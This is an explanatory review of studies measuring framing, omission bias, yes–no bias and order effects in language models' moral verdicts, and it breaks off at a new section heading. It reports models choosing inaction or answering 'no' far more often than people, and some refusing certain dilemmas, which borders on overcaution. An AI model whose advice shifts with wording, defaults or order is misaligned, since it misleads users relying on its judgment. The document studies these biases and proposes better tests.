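In *The Bias is in the Details*, Knipper, Knipper and colleagues (2025) tested 45 models on eight biases. In one of their examples, a model chooses between two equally qualified surgeons, one with an 11% mortality rate and the other with an 83% success rate. The first surgeon's success rate is 89%, so choosing the second counts as framing bias. Scored this way, Microsoft's Phi-4 gave biased answers to 18% of the framing questions, and the much smaller Phi-3.5-mini to 74%.

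A model might choose the second surgeon because of the framing, because it failed to subtract 11 from 100, or because it favors the last option. To test for framing, researchers can reverse the descriptions, so that the first surgeon has an 89% success rate and the second a 17% mortality rate, and see how many choices change. Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, do compare answers to two versions of each question. They found signs of all 30 biases they tested, including framing, in at least some of the 20 models, but their questions were about management decisions such as budgets and product launches.

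These surveys make it plausible that models' moral judgments shift when the same outcomes are described as losses rather than gains, but they can't show whether the shift is as large as it is in people. The disease problem would be a poor test because it is probably in the models' training data. A new problem with a different threat and different numbers would be more informative, if people answered it too. It should also put "exactly" before the numbers, because Mandel suggests that people read the "200" in the disease problem as a minimum.

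### Who tells the story, and how the verdict is requested

Most moral questions people bring to a chatbot are about quarrels with relatives and friends, told by one of the parties. The Reddit forum "Am I the Asshole?" collects such stories, and its members vote on who was in the wrong. For *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) took 2,939 of these stories from early 2025 and had Gemini 2.5 Flash rewrite each in 11 ways. GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5-72B then judged every version. The possible verdicts were that the narrator, the other party, both or neither was to blame, or that more information was needed.

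Van Nuenen and Sachdeva first measured how often the models disagreed with themselves when the text stayed the same. Any count of changed verdicts needs this baseline. If a model gives a verdict with probability $p$ and some other verdict with probability $1-p$, two runs of the same prompt will disagree with probability

$$2p(1-p)$$

A model that gives its usual verdict 90% of the time would contradict itself in 18% of pairs of answers, even with identical wording. The four models in this study were more consistent than that, disagreeing with themselves in 4% to 13% of stories and averaging 8.3%.

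Trivial edits, such as changing the weather or removing a sentence, changed 7.5% of verdicts, which is no more than the models' own inconsistency. Changing the point of view changed 24.3%, ranging from 17% for GPT-4.1 to 30% for Qwen. Retelling the story in the third person changed 27% of verdicts, and recasting it as a neutral first-person dilemma changed 21%. This is much better evidence of a framing effect than a changed answer to one trolley prompt, because it covers thousands of stories and clearly exceeds the models' own inconsistency.

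It is less clear which part of the rewriting was responsible. Both point-of-view versions also removed the forum's vocabulary, changing "Am I the asshole?" to a question about fault, and a person can be at fault in a quarrel without being an asshole. Some response to the point of view may also be reasonable, since people may be biased when they describe their own quarrels.

A third group of edits, which added a line meant to sway the verdict, changed 10.8% of verdicts. In one story, a man had questioned his girlfriend's wish for caffeinated tea because caffeine makes her anxious. When he ended with "I don't think I did anything wrong here" instead of asking whether he was in the wrong, three of the four models switched from blaming nobody to blaming him. Across all the stories, such self-justification raised blame of the narrator by only 1.9 percentage points. Saying that most people thought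 the narrator had overreacted raised it by 4.3 points. Other people's opinions are some evidence about what happened, so that shift isn't clearly a mistake.

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva also kept the story the same and changed how they asked for the verdict. Asking for an explanation before the verdict, rather than after it, changed 23% of verdicts. Moving the instructions into the system prompt, a separate message that tells the model how to behave, also changed 23%, ranging from 11% for Claude to 39% for GPT-4.1. They conclude that the form of the request matters more than any change to how the story is told. However, the tests of instructions and the tests of storytelling used different samples. For the tests of instructions, they selected equal numbers of stories with each of four verdicts. In the full collection, more than half of the verdicts blamed the other party, and those were by far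 the most stable. Verdicts on the selected stories were therefore easier to change, which inflates the effect of the instructions by comparison.

The largest change came from sending the story with no instructions, as an ordinary user might. The share of replies that blamed only the narrator fell from 38% to 9%, and about a fifth gave no verdict. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva report that 55% of verdicts changed, but another model had to infer the verdict from each free-form reply, and two human readers given the same task agreed on only 66% of replies. They agreed on 89% when deciding only whether the reply blamed the narrator, so the drop in blame is more trustworthy than the 55% figure. The drop also suggests that a model can blame the narrator less often in conversation than in a multiple-choice test.

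Four reasoning models also changed 19% of their verdicts on the selected stories. One of them, o3-mini, changed 17%, although it had given the same trolley answer to all four of Himmelreich's main prompts.

### Personal and impersonal harm

Psychologists call a harm personal when the agent inflicts it directly, such as by pushing the man off the bridge, and impersonal when the agent acts through something like a switch. In *A moral Turing test*, Garcia, Qian and Palminteri (2026) gave 60 scenarios, moral and non-moral, to 30 people and to two models of the GPT-3.5 family, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003. These models were years out of date when the study appeared. Both people and models endorsed impersonal harm more often than personal harm. The effect size (Cohen's d) was 0.69 for people, 2.23 for text-davinci-002 and 12.11 for text-davinci-003.

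The d of 12 is so large mainly because the newer model's answers varied so little. Some of the apparent amplification is probably real, though, because text-davinci-003 endorsed personal harm less often than people did.

Himmelreich's results allow a similar comparison for later models without the problems of using d. When both cases were described in full, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini always endorsed pulling the lever and never endorsed pushing the man, a gap of 100 percentage points. The gap was 51 points for o3 and 29 for o3-mini. These two reasoning models thus treated the cases more alike, but two models and one pair of dilemmas are too few to establish a pattern.

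Pushing a man and pulling a lever are different acts, and the doctrine of double effect, for example, treats them differently, although Garcia and colleagues call the difference between personal and impersonal harm a framing effect. A model that judges the two cases differently may share a human bias or a defensible human principle, and we can't determine which from its yes-or-no answers.

### Changes that may deserve a different verdict

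In *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, Sauter and Schirmer (2026) deliberately studied changes that might matter. They started from 302 dilemmas in which one option breaks a moral rule, such as "do not kill". In one dilemma, a gang has taken hostages, and the only way to save them is to kill its leader. One variant adds that the killing could prevent further crimes, another adds the hostages' terrified screams, and a third makes the hostages "your family".

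Some of these additions are better reasons than others to change the verdict. Preventing further crimes is a new benefit, so it would count in favor of the killing under most moral theories. People disagree about whether family ties justify breaking a rule, since many believe they have special duties to relatives and strict impartialists don't. The screams add the least, since anyone could guess that hostages are terrified, so a shift caused by them comes closest of the three to a framing effect.

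Sauter and Schirmer tested 22 models in November 2025, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Most shifts were between 5 and 15 percentage points toward breaking the rule. On average, the added consequences shifted the models' answers most, followed by the emotional details and then the relationships. GPT-5.1 shifted less than most models, by 5.3, 3.7 and 4.7 points. Each estimate combined three question formats, both orders of the options and ten repetitions, so a quirk of one format is unlikely to explain the results.

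The study did not include a variant with an irrelevant addition. The dilemmas with added consequences are about ten words longer than the originals, and any extra sentence about the hostages might have made saving them more prominent. The trivial edits that van Nuenen and Sachdeva used would have provided a comparison. Length is less likely to explain the effect of relationships, because "your family" adds almost no words.

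To compare models with people, Sauter and Schirmer gave 20 of the dilemmas to 132 volunteers, mostly young Europeans. Each volunteer saw one version of each dilemma. In the original versions, the volunteers chose to break the rule 57% of the time, whereas most models usually followed it. Relationships raised the volunteers' rate by 12.2 points, emotional details by 10.5 and consequences by 8.3.

Sauter and Schirmer infer that people and models are swayed by different things, since this order is the reverse of the models'. The evidence for this is weak. The 95% confidence intervals for the three human shifts overlap heavily (5 to 19 points, 4 to 18 and 4 to 13), so their true order could be different. The models' averages also come from the full set of dilemmas rather than the 20 that people answered. And people were told to follow their first intuition, which may have led them to favor family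 ties over calculation.

The 20 shared dilemmas allow a more direct test of whether the dilemmas that shifted people's judgments most also shifted a given model's most. A correlation of 1 would mean that the two rankings of dilemmas were identical, and 0 that they were unrelated. The correlations for GPT-5.1 were between 0.03 and 0.11, while those for the older GPT-4o-mini were higher, between 0.28 and 0.50. With only 20 dilemmas, a correlation must reach about 0.45 to be unlikely to arise by chance. Each model has three correlations, making 66 in total. Six of them reach that level, when chance alone would produce one or two, and 48 are positive. The models therefore seem to share a little of the human pattern, but the figures are too imprecise to show which models share the most.

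One difference between people and models seems specific to dilemmas that contain an explicit command, such as a military order to stand down while civilians are in danger. In these dilemmas, the added context changed people's judgments a great deal but hardly affected the models'. Sauter and Schirmer suspect that training models to follow instructions also leads them to defer to orders inside a story. They didn't test this, but it would be easy to remove the order and see whether the models then respond to the context.

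### The least that a credible test needs

None of these studies meets every requirement for a convincing test of moral framing, but together they show how to build one. To test whether a model's verdicts change between "save" and "kill" wordings, a researcher needs perhaps 100 new dilemmas, each in both wordings, and independent readers to confirm that the two versions state the same facts. The model should give mixed answers to most of the dilemmas, because a model that approves 100% of the time can't approve more often when the wording changes. A few dilemmas with obvious answers will show whether the model can follow the layout.

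A researcher needs to vary the format along with the wording. Two ways of asking the question, two orders of the options and two sets of labels make eight formats. If the word "save" raises approval in all eight, the model shows a framing effect. If "save" raises approval in some formats and lowers it in others, the shifts may cancel out in the average, so the researcher should report each format separately.

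A third version of each dilemma, with an irrelevant change such as the weather, shows how much any edit affects the model's verdicts, and repeated runs of identical prompts show how much the verdicts vary without an edit. This variation increases the number of changed verdicts but has no consistent direction, so researchers should report both the number of changes and the net shift toward approval. They should send all the versions in mixed order during the same period, and record the date, the model version and any code that identifies the surrounding software.

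Refusals need to be counted separately from verdicts. Suppose the model never refuses the "save" wording and approves of the act in 60% of replies, but refuses the "kill" wording half the time and approves in 30% of replies. It then approves in 60% of its actual verdicts under both wordings. The gap in overall approval looks like a large framing effect, but it reflects a change in how willing the model is to answer and is no evidence that the wording changed its judgment.

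A researcher must also put the same dilemmas to people, compare the shifts in percentage points, and base her margins of error on the number of dilemmas. She should preregister the prompts, because with eight formats it would be easy to publish only the one with the biggest effect. With three versions, eight formats and ten repetitions, 100 dilemmas require 24,000 replies from each model, which is fewer than van Nuenen and Sachdeva collected per model for their rewritten stories.

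## Paired questions that separate inaction from saying "no"

A "no" to "Should I pull the lever?" can reflect a preference for inaction or a tendency to say "no". Himmelreich separated the two for one dilemma by reversing the question. To measure omission bias, researchers have to do this for many dilemmas and also change what happens if nobody acts.

### How the two biases come apart

404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* uses the example of someone on an important call whose roommate has a serious problem. One version of the question is whether to leave the call to help, and the other is whether to stay on it.

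Suppose a model says "yes" 10% of the time when asked about leaving and 60% of the time when asked about staying. Staying is inaction, because the person is already on the call. The model chooses it in 90% of its answers to the first question, by saying "no", and in 60% of its answers to the second, by saying "yes", for an average of 75%. It says "no" to the first question 90% of the time and to the second 40% of the time, for an average of 65%. A model with no bias, and no preference between the call and the roommate, would score 50% on both measures, so this one leans toward staying by 25 points and toward "no" by 15. Researchers often report the lean toward "no" as the 30-point gap between the two rates of staying, 90% and 60%, which is twice as large.

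These two questions still don't show why the model favors staying. It may dislike acting, or it may think that the call matters more than the roommate. To find out, a researcher has to swap the default. Suppose the call hasn't started and the person is already sitting with the roommate. Helping is now what happens if the person does nothing, and going to the meeting is the action. Let $h$ be the model's lean toward helping, $i$ its lean toward inaction and $n$ its lean toward "no", all in percentage points. If the leans simply add up, the four possible questions have these "yes" rates:

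| Situation | Question | "Yes" means | Rate of "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the call | Leave to help? | Acting, helping | $50 + h - i - n$ |
| On the call | Stay in the meeting? | Not acting, not helping | $50 - h + i - n$ |
| With the roommate | Go to the meeting? | Acting, not helping | $50 - h - i - n$ |
| With the roommate | Stay with the roommate? | Not acting, helping | $50 + h + i - n$ |

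The first two answers, 10% and 60%, give $n = 15$ and $i - h = 25$. Suppose the model says "yes" to going to the meeting 10% of the time and to staying with the roommate 60% of the time. Then $i + h = 25$, so $i$ is 25 and $h$ is zero, which means the model has an omission bias and no preference between the roommate and the meeting. If it instead says "yes" to going 60% of the time and to staying 10% of the time, then $i + h = -25$, so $i$ is zero and $h$ is −25, which means the model has no omission bias and prefers the meeting.

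### The same dilemmas for people and models

In *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) gave realistic dilemmas to people and to four models released by 2024: GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1-Instruct. They asked the models either to advise someone or to answer as a participant would.

Their first study compared the models with a representative sample of 285 Americans on 22 dilemmas. Thirteen were moral dilemmas that set costs and benefits against a moral rule, such as whether to allow medically assisted suicide. The other nine were collective action problems, which set a person's own interests against the group's, such as whether to save water during a drought.

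In the moral dilemmas, the models usually chose inaction and did so more often than people. Dolan (2025) reports in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* that this was true whether or not acting meant breaking a moral rule. So the models weren't simply strict rule-followers, who would act whenever a rule required it. In the collective action problems, the models made more altruistic choices than people.

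The second study, which was preregistered and had 474 participants, reworded the questions to test for a yes–no bias. The models still preferred inaction, but most also leaned toward "no", so asking the same question the other way round could reverse their advice. *Large Language Models Amplify Human Biases in Moral Decision-Making*, an earlier version of the paper, names GPT-4o as the exception.

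For the third study, also preregistered, Cheung and colleagues adapted everyday dilemmas from the "Am I the Asshole?" forum and gave them to 491 people. The models again showed both biases. The gap between the two wordings averaged 4.6 percentage points for people and ranged from 9.8 to 33.7 points for the four models, 404 Media reports. This suggests that people have a much smaller bias than the models, though Dolan describes people as free of it.

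Some of the models' "no" answers may be consistent. 404 Media paraphrases the pairs as "AITA for doing X?" and "AITA if I don't do X?", where AITA stands for the forum's name. Someone who thinks either choice is fine can answer "no" to both. Answering "no" to both "Do you leave?" and "Do you stay?" would be inconsistent, since the person has to do one or the other. But people could also think either choice was fine, and their gap was small, so leniency could explain the models' gap only if the models are much more lenient than people.

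The clearest figures on omission bias come from questions about helping others, such as whether to quit a job that you hate but that helps many people. People chose the altruistic option about half the time, whether or not it required them to act. The models also chose it about half the time when it required action, but on average 99.25% of the time when it required no action.

If the wording of the questions was balanced, $n$ drops out and the formulas above give $50 + h + i = 99.25$ and $50 + h - i = 50$, so $h$ and $i$ are both about 25 points. The models then leaned about equally toward helping and toward inaction, and the two leans canceled out when helping took effort. The true leans may be larger, because a rate of 99.25% has almost no room to rise.

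On these questions the models show a bias that people lack. In the 13 moral dilemmas, people also favored inaction, and the models amplified that bias. A preference for inaction would make the models look almost perfectly selfless on a test where the generous choice is usually to do nothing. But it can't explain all of the altruism in the first study, because some of its generous choices, such as donating money, are actions.

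The main weakness of this evidence is that it rests on only 13 dilemmas. A single odd dilemma can move a model's average by almost 8 points, however many times the model answers it. Cheung and colleagues' fourth study, which looked for the source of the biases by comparing versions of Llama 3.1, doesn't remove this weakness.

### A benchmark of 218 pairs

Lee and colleagues built a larger test called OMIT. They started with 680 deliberately ambiguous scenarios from MoralChoice, a 2023 collection of moral dilemmas, and had GPT-5 rewrite each one as a pair. The injured deer example is one of these pairs.

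In another pair, you owe an old debt to a relative who is now much richer than you. Repaying it would strain your finances, but keeping the money would break a promise. In the first version, you haven't started the repayment and must decide whether to make it. In the second, you have scheduled a bank transfer for tomorrow morning and must decide whether to cancel it. The instructions to GPT-5 ruled out versions in which a boss or commander was about to act, since a model might decline to interfere out of obedience.

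This process produced 657 usable pairs. Lee and colleagues wanted hard cases, partly because Ritov and Baron had found that people were more reluctant to vaccinate when the risks were ambiguous. To find them, they had GPT-4.1-mini answer every pair in five roles, each committed to a different moral theory, such as utilitarianism or Kantian ethics. They kept the 218 pairs in which at least one role consistently favored one outcome and another consistently favored the opposite. The models under test then answered the two versions of each pair in separate conversations, with no assigned role and only a "yes" or "no".

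Each pair of answers falls into one of four types. If $N_{NN}$ is the number of pairs with two "no" answers, $N_{YY}$ the number with two "yes" answers, and $n$ the number of pairs with two readable answers, the three scores are

$$\text{omission bias rate} = \frac{N_{NN}}{n}, \qquad \text{action bias rate} = \frac{N_{YY}}{n}$$

$$\text{frame-consistent rate} = \frac{N_{YN} + N_{NY}}{n}$$

The three rates add up to 1. The table gives them as percentages, first for the eight models in the main test and then for five more from an appendix. The last column is the omission rate minus the action rate.

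| Model | Omission | Action | Consistent | Omission minus action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 55.0 | 0.9 | 44.0 | 54.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 49.1 | 5.0 | 45.9 | 44.1 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 45.0 | 2.3 | 52.8 | 42.7 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 29.8 | 4.6 | 65.6 | 25.2 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 27.4 | 8.4 | 64.2 | 19.0 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 16.5 | 1.4 | 82.1 | 15.1 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 11.0 | 4.6 | 84.4 | 6.4 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 6.3 | 22.7 | 71.0 | −16.4 |
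| *Additional models* | | | | |
| GLM-4.6 | 25.2 | 2.3 | 72.5 | 22.9 |
| DeepSeek Chat | 22.0 | 1.8 | 76.2 | 20.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.9 | 0.5 | 81.7 | 17.4 |
| Grok 4.3 | 11.9 | 14.7 | 73.4 | −2.8 |
| GPT-4o | 6.0 | 8.7 | 85.3 | −2.7 |

The last column matters because inconsistency alone produces some pairs of "no" answers. A model that answered by coin toss would answer "no" to both versions 25% of the time and "yes" to both another 25% of the time. Its omission bias rate would be 25% even though it had no bias toward inaction. Subtracting the action rate removes this noise.

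GPT-4o and Grok 4.3 sometimes contradict themselves, but with no clear lean toward "yes" or "no". GPT-4o answered "no" to both versions of 13 scenarios and "yes" to both versions of 19. For Grok 4.3, the counts were 26 and 32. These differences are small enough to be chance, although Lee and colleagues conclude from the appendix that omission bias is still observable in the additional models.

Gemini 2.0 Flash had the lowest omission rate of the original eight models, but it answered "yes" to both versions more than three times as often as it answered "no" to both. In the deer case, answering "yes" twice means having the deer killed when the friend is waiting and sparing it when the friend is about to kill it. The model's verdicts can therefore change with the default despite its low omission rate, and when they do, they tend to favor intervening.

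In all three model families tested at two sizes, the larger model had the lower omission rate. For Gemma and Llama, the lean toward "no" also shrank a lot. Qwen's improvement was mostly in general consistency. Both kinds of contradiction became rarer, but the difference between them fell only from 19.0 to 15.1 points. Lee and colleagues don't treat the pattern as a general effect of size, because models of different sizes may also differ in their training.

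### What two "no" answers can mean

Of the four kinds of question in the roommate example, OMIT asks only the two in which "yes" means acting. The average rate of "no" answers across those two is $50 + i + n$, so the benchmark measures the sum of the lean toward inaction and the lean toward "no". A model that answered "no" to every question would score 100% for omission bias. The appendices contain no separate control for a yes–no bias.

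Adding a third and fourth question to each pair would fix this. In the second version of the deer case, for instance, the question could be "Will you let your friend go ahead?" A model biased toward inaction would then say "yes", while one biased toward saying "no" would still say "no".

GPT-4o-mini's answers suggest that the two leans can't be a single habit of saying "no". In OMIT it said "no" to both versions of 45% of the scenarios, but in Himmelreich's trolley tests it said "yes" even when that meant doing nothing. Either its lean toward inaction in OMIT is strong enough to overcome a lean toward "yes", or whether it leans toward "yes" or "no" depends on the question. If the second is true, researchers can't measure a model's yes–no bias on one set of dilemmas and subtract it from the model's score on another.

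GPT-4o's results are harder to explain. It was the one model that didn't tend to answer "no" in Cheung and colleagues' earlier version, so its OMIT score should mostly reflect omission bias, and that score shows none. Yet Dolan reports that Cheung and colleagues found their biases across the different models. The two tests used different dilemmas, and OpenAI may have changed GPT-4o between them, as it seems to have done during Himmelreich's test.

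A model may also answer "no" twice because of *status quo bias*, a preference for keeping things as they are. *CogBias* (2026), a paper on measuring such biases in language models, notes that Ritov and Baron separated this bias from omission bias experimentally in 1992. The two usually coincide, but not always. For example, if a patient's medication will stop tonight unless a doctor renews the prescription, continuing the treatment requires an action. In OMIT, doing nothing always leaves the expected course of events in place, so the benchmark can't separate a reluctance to act from a reluctance to disturb a plan.

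That second reluctance is sometimes sensible. Someone who has scheduled a repayment has presumably already thought about whether to make it. If you are undecided about the debt, it is reasonable to trust your earlier decision and let the transfer go through, and also reasonable not to start a repayment you never decided on. OMIT counts these two "no" answers, which have opposite outcomes, as omission bias. The friend who is about to euthanize the deer raises a similar problem, because he knows how to do it and has apparently judged that it should be done. A computer fault that set events in motion would not be evidence of anyone's judgment, so it would make a cleaner default.

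The selection of scenarios also raises the scores. The original eight models averaged an omission rate of about 17% on 218 scenarios drawn at random from all 657 usable pairs, compared with 30% on the selected ones. The five additional models averaged 7.5% on the random scenarios and 16.6% on the selected ones. Choosing the longest scenarios instead had no reliable effect, so length alone doesn't explain the increase. Lee and colleagues present the higher rate as evidence that their selection works, which is fair for a test designed to expose a bias. But the 30% figure describes the models' answers to unusually contested cases and is a poor guide to how often they favor inaction in moral questions generally.

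OMIT has no human answers either. People, too, may well contradict themselves more often on contested scenarios, and the average human effect of 0.45 from earlier research can't be converted into a rate on this benchmark because most of that research used ratings of blame or wrongness. The results show which models say "no" to both versions more often than others, but not whether any of these models has more omission bias than people, which only Cheung and colleagues tested directly.

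### Word, position and verdict

Reversing a question shows that the wording changed a model's answer, but not which part of the wording did. *A Multifaceted Analysis of Negative Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) distinguishes a "no" that expresses a model's belief from one that the answer format produces. If a model answers "no" when asked whether 1 + 1 equals 2, it may have the arithmetic wrong or it may just be biased toward the word "no". The paper's test is to ask the same question twice, once for a "yes" or "no" and once as a choice between two listed options. If negative answers are more common in the yes-or-no format, that format is at least partly responsible.

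*Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) extends this work with 20 dilemmas, some of them from Cheung and colleagues, and ten newer models from the Claude, GPT and Gemini families. Huang tested most of the models at several levels of reasoning, for a total of 23 configurations and about 1.35 million answers. The main analysis covers 18 of the dilemmas, because two about veterinary medicine triggered refusals from some companies' models.

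Huang asked whether the model approved of a course of action and, separately, whether it opposed it. He also varied whether the prompt offered "yes or no" or "no or yes". Let $d_1$ be the gap in support for the action between the "approve" and "oppose" questions when "yes" comes first, and $d_2$ the same gap when "no" comes first. A negative gap means that the model supports the action less often when support takes a "yes". The effect of the word and the effect of its position are then

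$$b_{\text{word}} = \frac{d_1 + d_2}{2}, \qquad b_{\text{position}} = \frac{d_1 - d_2}{2}$$

and they add up to $d_1$.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning had the largest gap, −91 percentage points with "yes" first. Of this, −70 came from a bias toward the word "no" and −21 from a bias toward whichever option came last. With "no" first, the two effects oppose each other and the gap is −49, so reversing the order would nearly halve this model's apparent yes–no bias. The exact figures are uncertain because some of its answers were unreadable, but Claude Haiku 4.5 showed the same pattern with a gap of −74.

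The newer models don't all lean the same way. Claude Sonnet 5 leaned slightly toward "yes", and GPT-5.4-mini without reasoning had almost no gap. Cheung and colleagues found that most models lean toward "no", which was accurate for the models they tested but can't safely be assumed of later ones. The bias also doesn't simply fade with each release, since Claude Opus 5 without reasoning still measurably favored particular words and positions.

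Huang also replaced "yes" and "no" with neutral labels such as A and B, varying which label meant the affirmative reply and which came first. This revealed what he calls *verdict attachment*, a preference for affirming the question whatever it asks, even without the word "yes". GPT-5.6 Luna without reasoning had the strongest attachment, at 42 points, although its gap on the ordinary yes/no questions was only −8 and may have been due to chance.

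A pull toward the word "no" may cancel Luna's preference for affirming, which would reconcile these results. Huang argues that Luna would pass a test that only reverses the question, even though the test would miss Luna's largest bias. That is a serious problem for a researcher who switches between formats, but less so for someone who asks Luna plain yes/no questions, because they would get fairly consistent answers.

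Huang treats "approve" and "oppose" as opposites, but someone who is undecided may do neither and can truthfully say "no" to both questions. OMIT's results for Sonnet 4.5 suggest that this matters. If a 91-point gap had carried over to OMIT's questions, the model would have answered "no" to both versions of almost every scenario. It did so for only 17.9% of them and was consistent on 81.7%. OMIT's question is "Will you do it?" and hedging isn't allowed, which leaves less room for neutrality, although its dilemmas are also different. Sonnet 4.5's tendency to say "no" therefore seems to depend heavily on the question. This is mildly reassuring about OMIT, but 39 of the model's 40 contradictions there were still pairs of "no" answers.

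### Why close cases show more bias

Huang's results also help to explain why contested scenarios raise the omission rate. He first measured each model's stance on each dilemma without yes/no questions, by having it rate the two courses of action separately on numerical scales. The stance, $\theta$, runs from −1 (firmly against the action) to 1 (firmly for it). He then modeled the chance that a model supports the action as

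$$p_{\pm} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta \pm m)/s}}$$

where $m$ is the strength of the pull from the wording, with a plus sign when the pull favors the action and a minus sign when it goes against it. The number $s$ describes how gradually the model moves from one verdict to the other as its stance changes.

Suppose $m$ and $s$ are both 0.2. If the model is undecided ($\theta = 0$), it supports the action 73% of the time under one wording and 27% under the other, a gap of 46 points. If it is firmly in favor ($\theta = 0.8$), the same pull produces rates of about 99% and 95%, a gap of only 4 points.

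The same reasoning plausibly applies to a pull toward inaction. Lee and colleagues chose scenarios on which moral theories disagree, so the models probably favored neither option strongly, and in such cases even a moderate pull can change many answers. Two benchmarks with different dilemmas could therefore give very different bias rates for the same model, and a low rate may only mean that the model strongly favored one option in most of the dilemmas.

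In Huang's data, two models had small gaps, apparently for different reasons. GPT-5.4-mini without reasoning was close to undecided on 17 of the 18 dilemmas and still had almost no gap, so the wording had little influence on it. Gemini 3 Flash was close to undecided on only three dilemmas, and the fitted model suggests that it has two sizable, opposing pulls, one toward "no" and one toward the first option.

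Researchers can avoid much of this by not asking for a "yes" or "no". In a final experiment, Huang let the models say in their own words what they would do, and had two other models classify the replies. Both classifiers found a clear decision in 97.5% of 23,035 replies, and they never assigned opposite decisions to the same reply. The decisions also matched the models' numerical ratings, with a typical correlation of 0.87. If researchers presented OMIT's pairs this way, the default would still change between the two versions, but a habit of saying "no" could no longer be mistaken for a preference for doing nothing.

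## Experiments that present cases in sequence

Most of the experiments described so far used a new conversation for each question. Users often ask several questions in one conversation, and companies that use models to review comments or claims may run many items through the same conversation to save money. Whatever came earlier can then affect the model's next verdict.

Researchers use the term "order effect" for at least four different influences. The table illustrates them with a teacher who must decide what to do about an essay with a borrowed paragraph.

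| Influence | What the teacher does first | Would a new conversation remove it for a model? |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier cases | Reads a wholly copied essay | Yes |
| Own earlier verdicts | Fails five students in a row | Yes |
| Recorded verdicts of others | Sees the mark a colleague gave this essay or a similar one | Only if the new prompt leaves the record out |
| Order of evidence within one case | Reads the student's excuse before the paragraph instead of after it | No |

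The next verdict can move toward the earlier case (*assimilation*) or away from it (*contrast*), and people show both effects. Schwitzgebel and Cushman's participants showed assimilation, rating the switch case as worse when it followed a harsher case. *Think Before You Lie* (2026), a study of how models handle dilemmas about honesty, cites older research that found contrast, with a bad deed seeming less severe after a worse one.

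A model is open to these influences because the software gives it the whole conversation with each new message, and every token of the reply depends on all of that text. A new conversation starts without the text, which is the model's only record of the earlier cases, so the model is in exactly the state it was in before it read the first one. A person who has judged the footbridge case can't return to their earlier state. Starting a new conversation for each case can therefore prevent some order effects in models, provided that the software doesn't carry over notes from earlier conversations, as the memory features of some chat products do.

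### A character's past deeds

*Echoes of Deeds* (La Cava and Tagarelli, 2026) tested whether an unrelated good or bad deed changes a later moral choice. The prompt told the model that it was a character such as Alex and described one good, bad or neutral thing Alex did last week. The model then had to decide, as Alex, whether to return all, half or none of a €30 credit that a utility company had paid by mistake, for example. The study ran 120 pairs of histories and decisions on eight small open models with 1 to 9 billion parameters, including Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B.

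Five of the eight models gave the most moral option a higher probability after a good history than after a bad one, an effect called assimilation. The difference was 15.4 percentage points for Gemma 2 9B and between 2.4 and 5.3 points for the other four. Psychologists have also found that people sometimes do the opposite and treat a good deed as a license to be selfish later, but these models showed little sign of that.

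Someone who behaved well last week is more likely to behave well today, so it is reasonable for a model playing a character to take that character's past deeds into account. La Cava and Tagarelli tested whether this explained the effect of a good deed by attributing the deed to someone other than Alex. The effect shrank in four models, as it should if the deed is evidence about Alex. But in three models, including Gemma 2 9B, someone else's good deed still made Alex more likely to choose the moral option. This looks more like a bias, but it may be a response to cheerful text in general, since pleasant events with no moral content also had some effect in three models.

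They also found a pattern in each model's internal activity that distinguished good histories from neutral ones. Adding this pattern while the model read a neutral history raised the probability of the moral option by up to 17 points. In most models, this had a larger effect than describing a good deed.

### Past cases and their recorded outcomes

The facts of a past case and its verdict can shift a model's decision in different directions. In *Precedent Labels and Facts Shift LLM Approval Decisions in Opposite Directions*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) separated these effects in decisions about refunds and claims. In one example, a customer wants a refund for a video game because an update removed its advertised online mode. He has played for three hours, and the store guarantees refunds only below two, so the request is a close call.

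Yao and colleagues gave DeepSeek V4.1 Flash a store's rules, a request and three similar past cases. The rules were paraphrases of nine real policies, and the model had sometimes approved and sometimes denied each of the 65 requests. The researchers independently varied whether the facts of the past cases supported approval or denial and whether the record showed "approve", "deny" or no decision. The table shows how often the model approved the requests in the experiment.

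| Recorded decisions | Facts of past cases support approval | Facts of past cases support denial |
|---|---|---|
| Approve | 44.1% | 73.6% |
| None | 33.1% | 59.2% |
| Deny | 5.6% | 28.7% |

Changing the recorded decisions on earlier cases from "deny" to "approve" raised the model's approval rate by an average of 41.7 points, an assimilation effect. The facts of the earlier cases had a contrast effect. With no decisions on record, the model approved 26.2 points less often after cases that deserved approval than after cases that deserved denial. GPT-5.6 Luna showed both effects, at 32.7 and 21.0 points.

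As a result, the model approved fewer requests after seeing correct records, even when those records were approvals. It approved 55.1% of requests when it saw no past cases, 44.1% after deserving cases correctly marked "approve", and 28.7% after undeserving cases correctly marked "deny".

The contrast could be a reasonable correction if the deserving cases revealed what was wrong with the new request. To check this, Yao and colleagues had three people judge 40 of the requests. The contrast was about the same for requests that people would approve (24.6 points) as for those they would deny (23.3 points), so it often moved the model away from the human answer. The experiment can't show whether the model raised its standard after seeing strong cases or noticed what the new request lacked and gave that too much weight.

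The effect of the recorded decisions is easier to defend, because treating nearly identical cases alike is a normal reason to follow precedent. Changing the recorded decisions moved approval by 43 points when the past cases were near-copies of the request, but by only 9 points when they were near-copies of a different request under the same policy. This difference remained large, at 22 points, when the past cases were less similar.

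These were decisions under company rules, and Yao and colleagues chose cases that could reasonably go either way. The shifts would therefore probably be smaller in moral dilemmas with clearer answers.

### Scores left by an earlier judge

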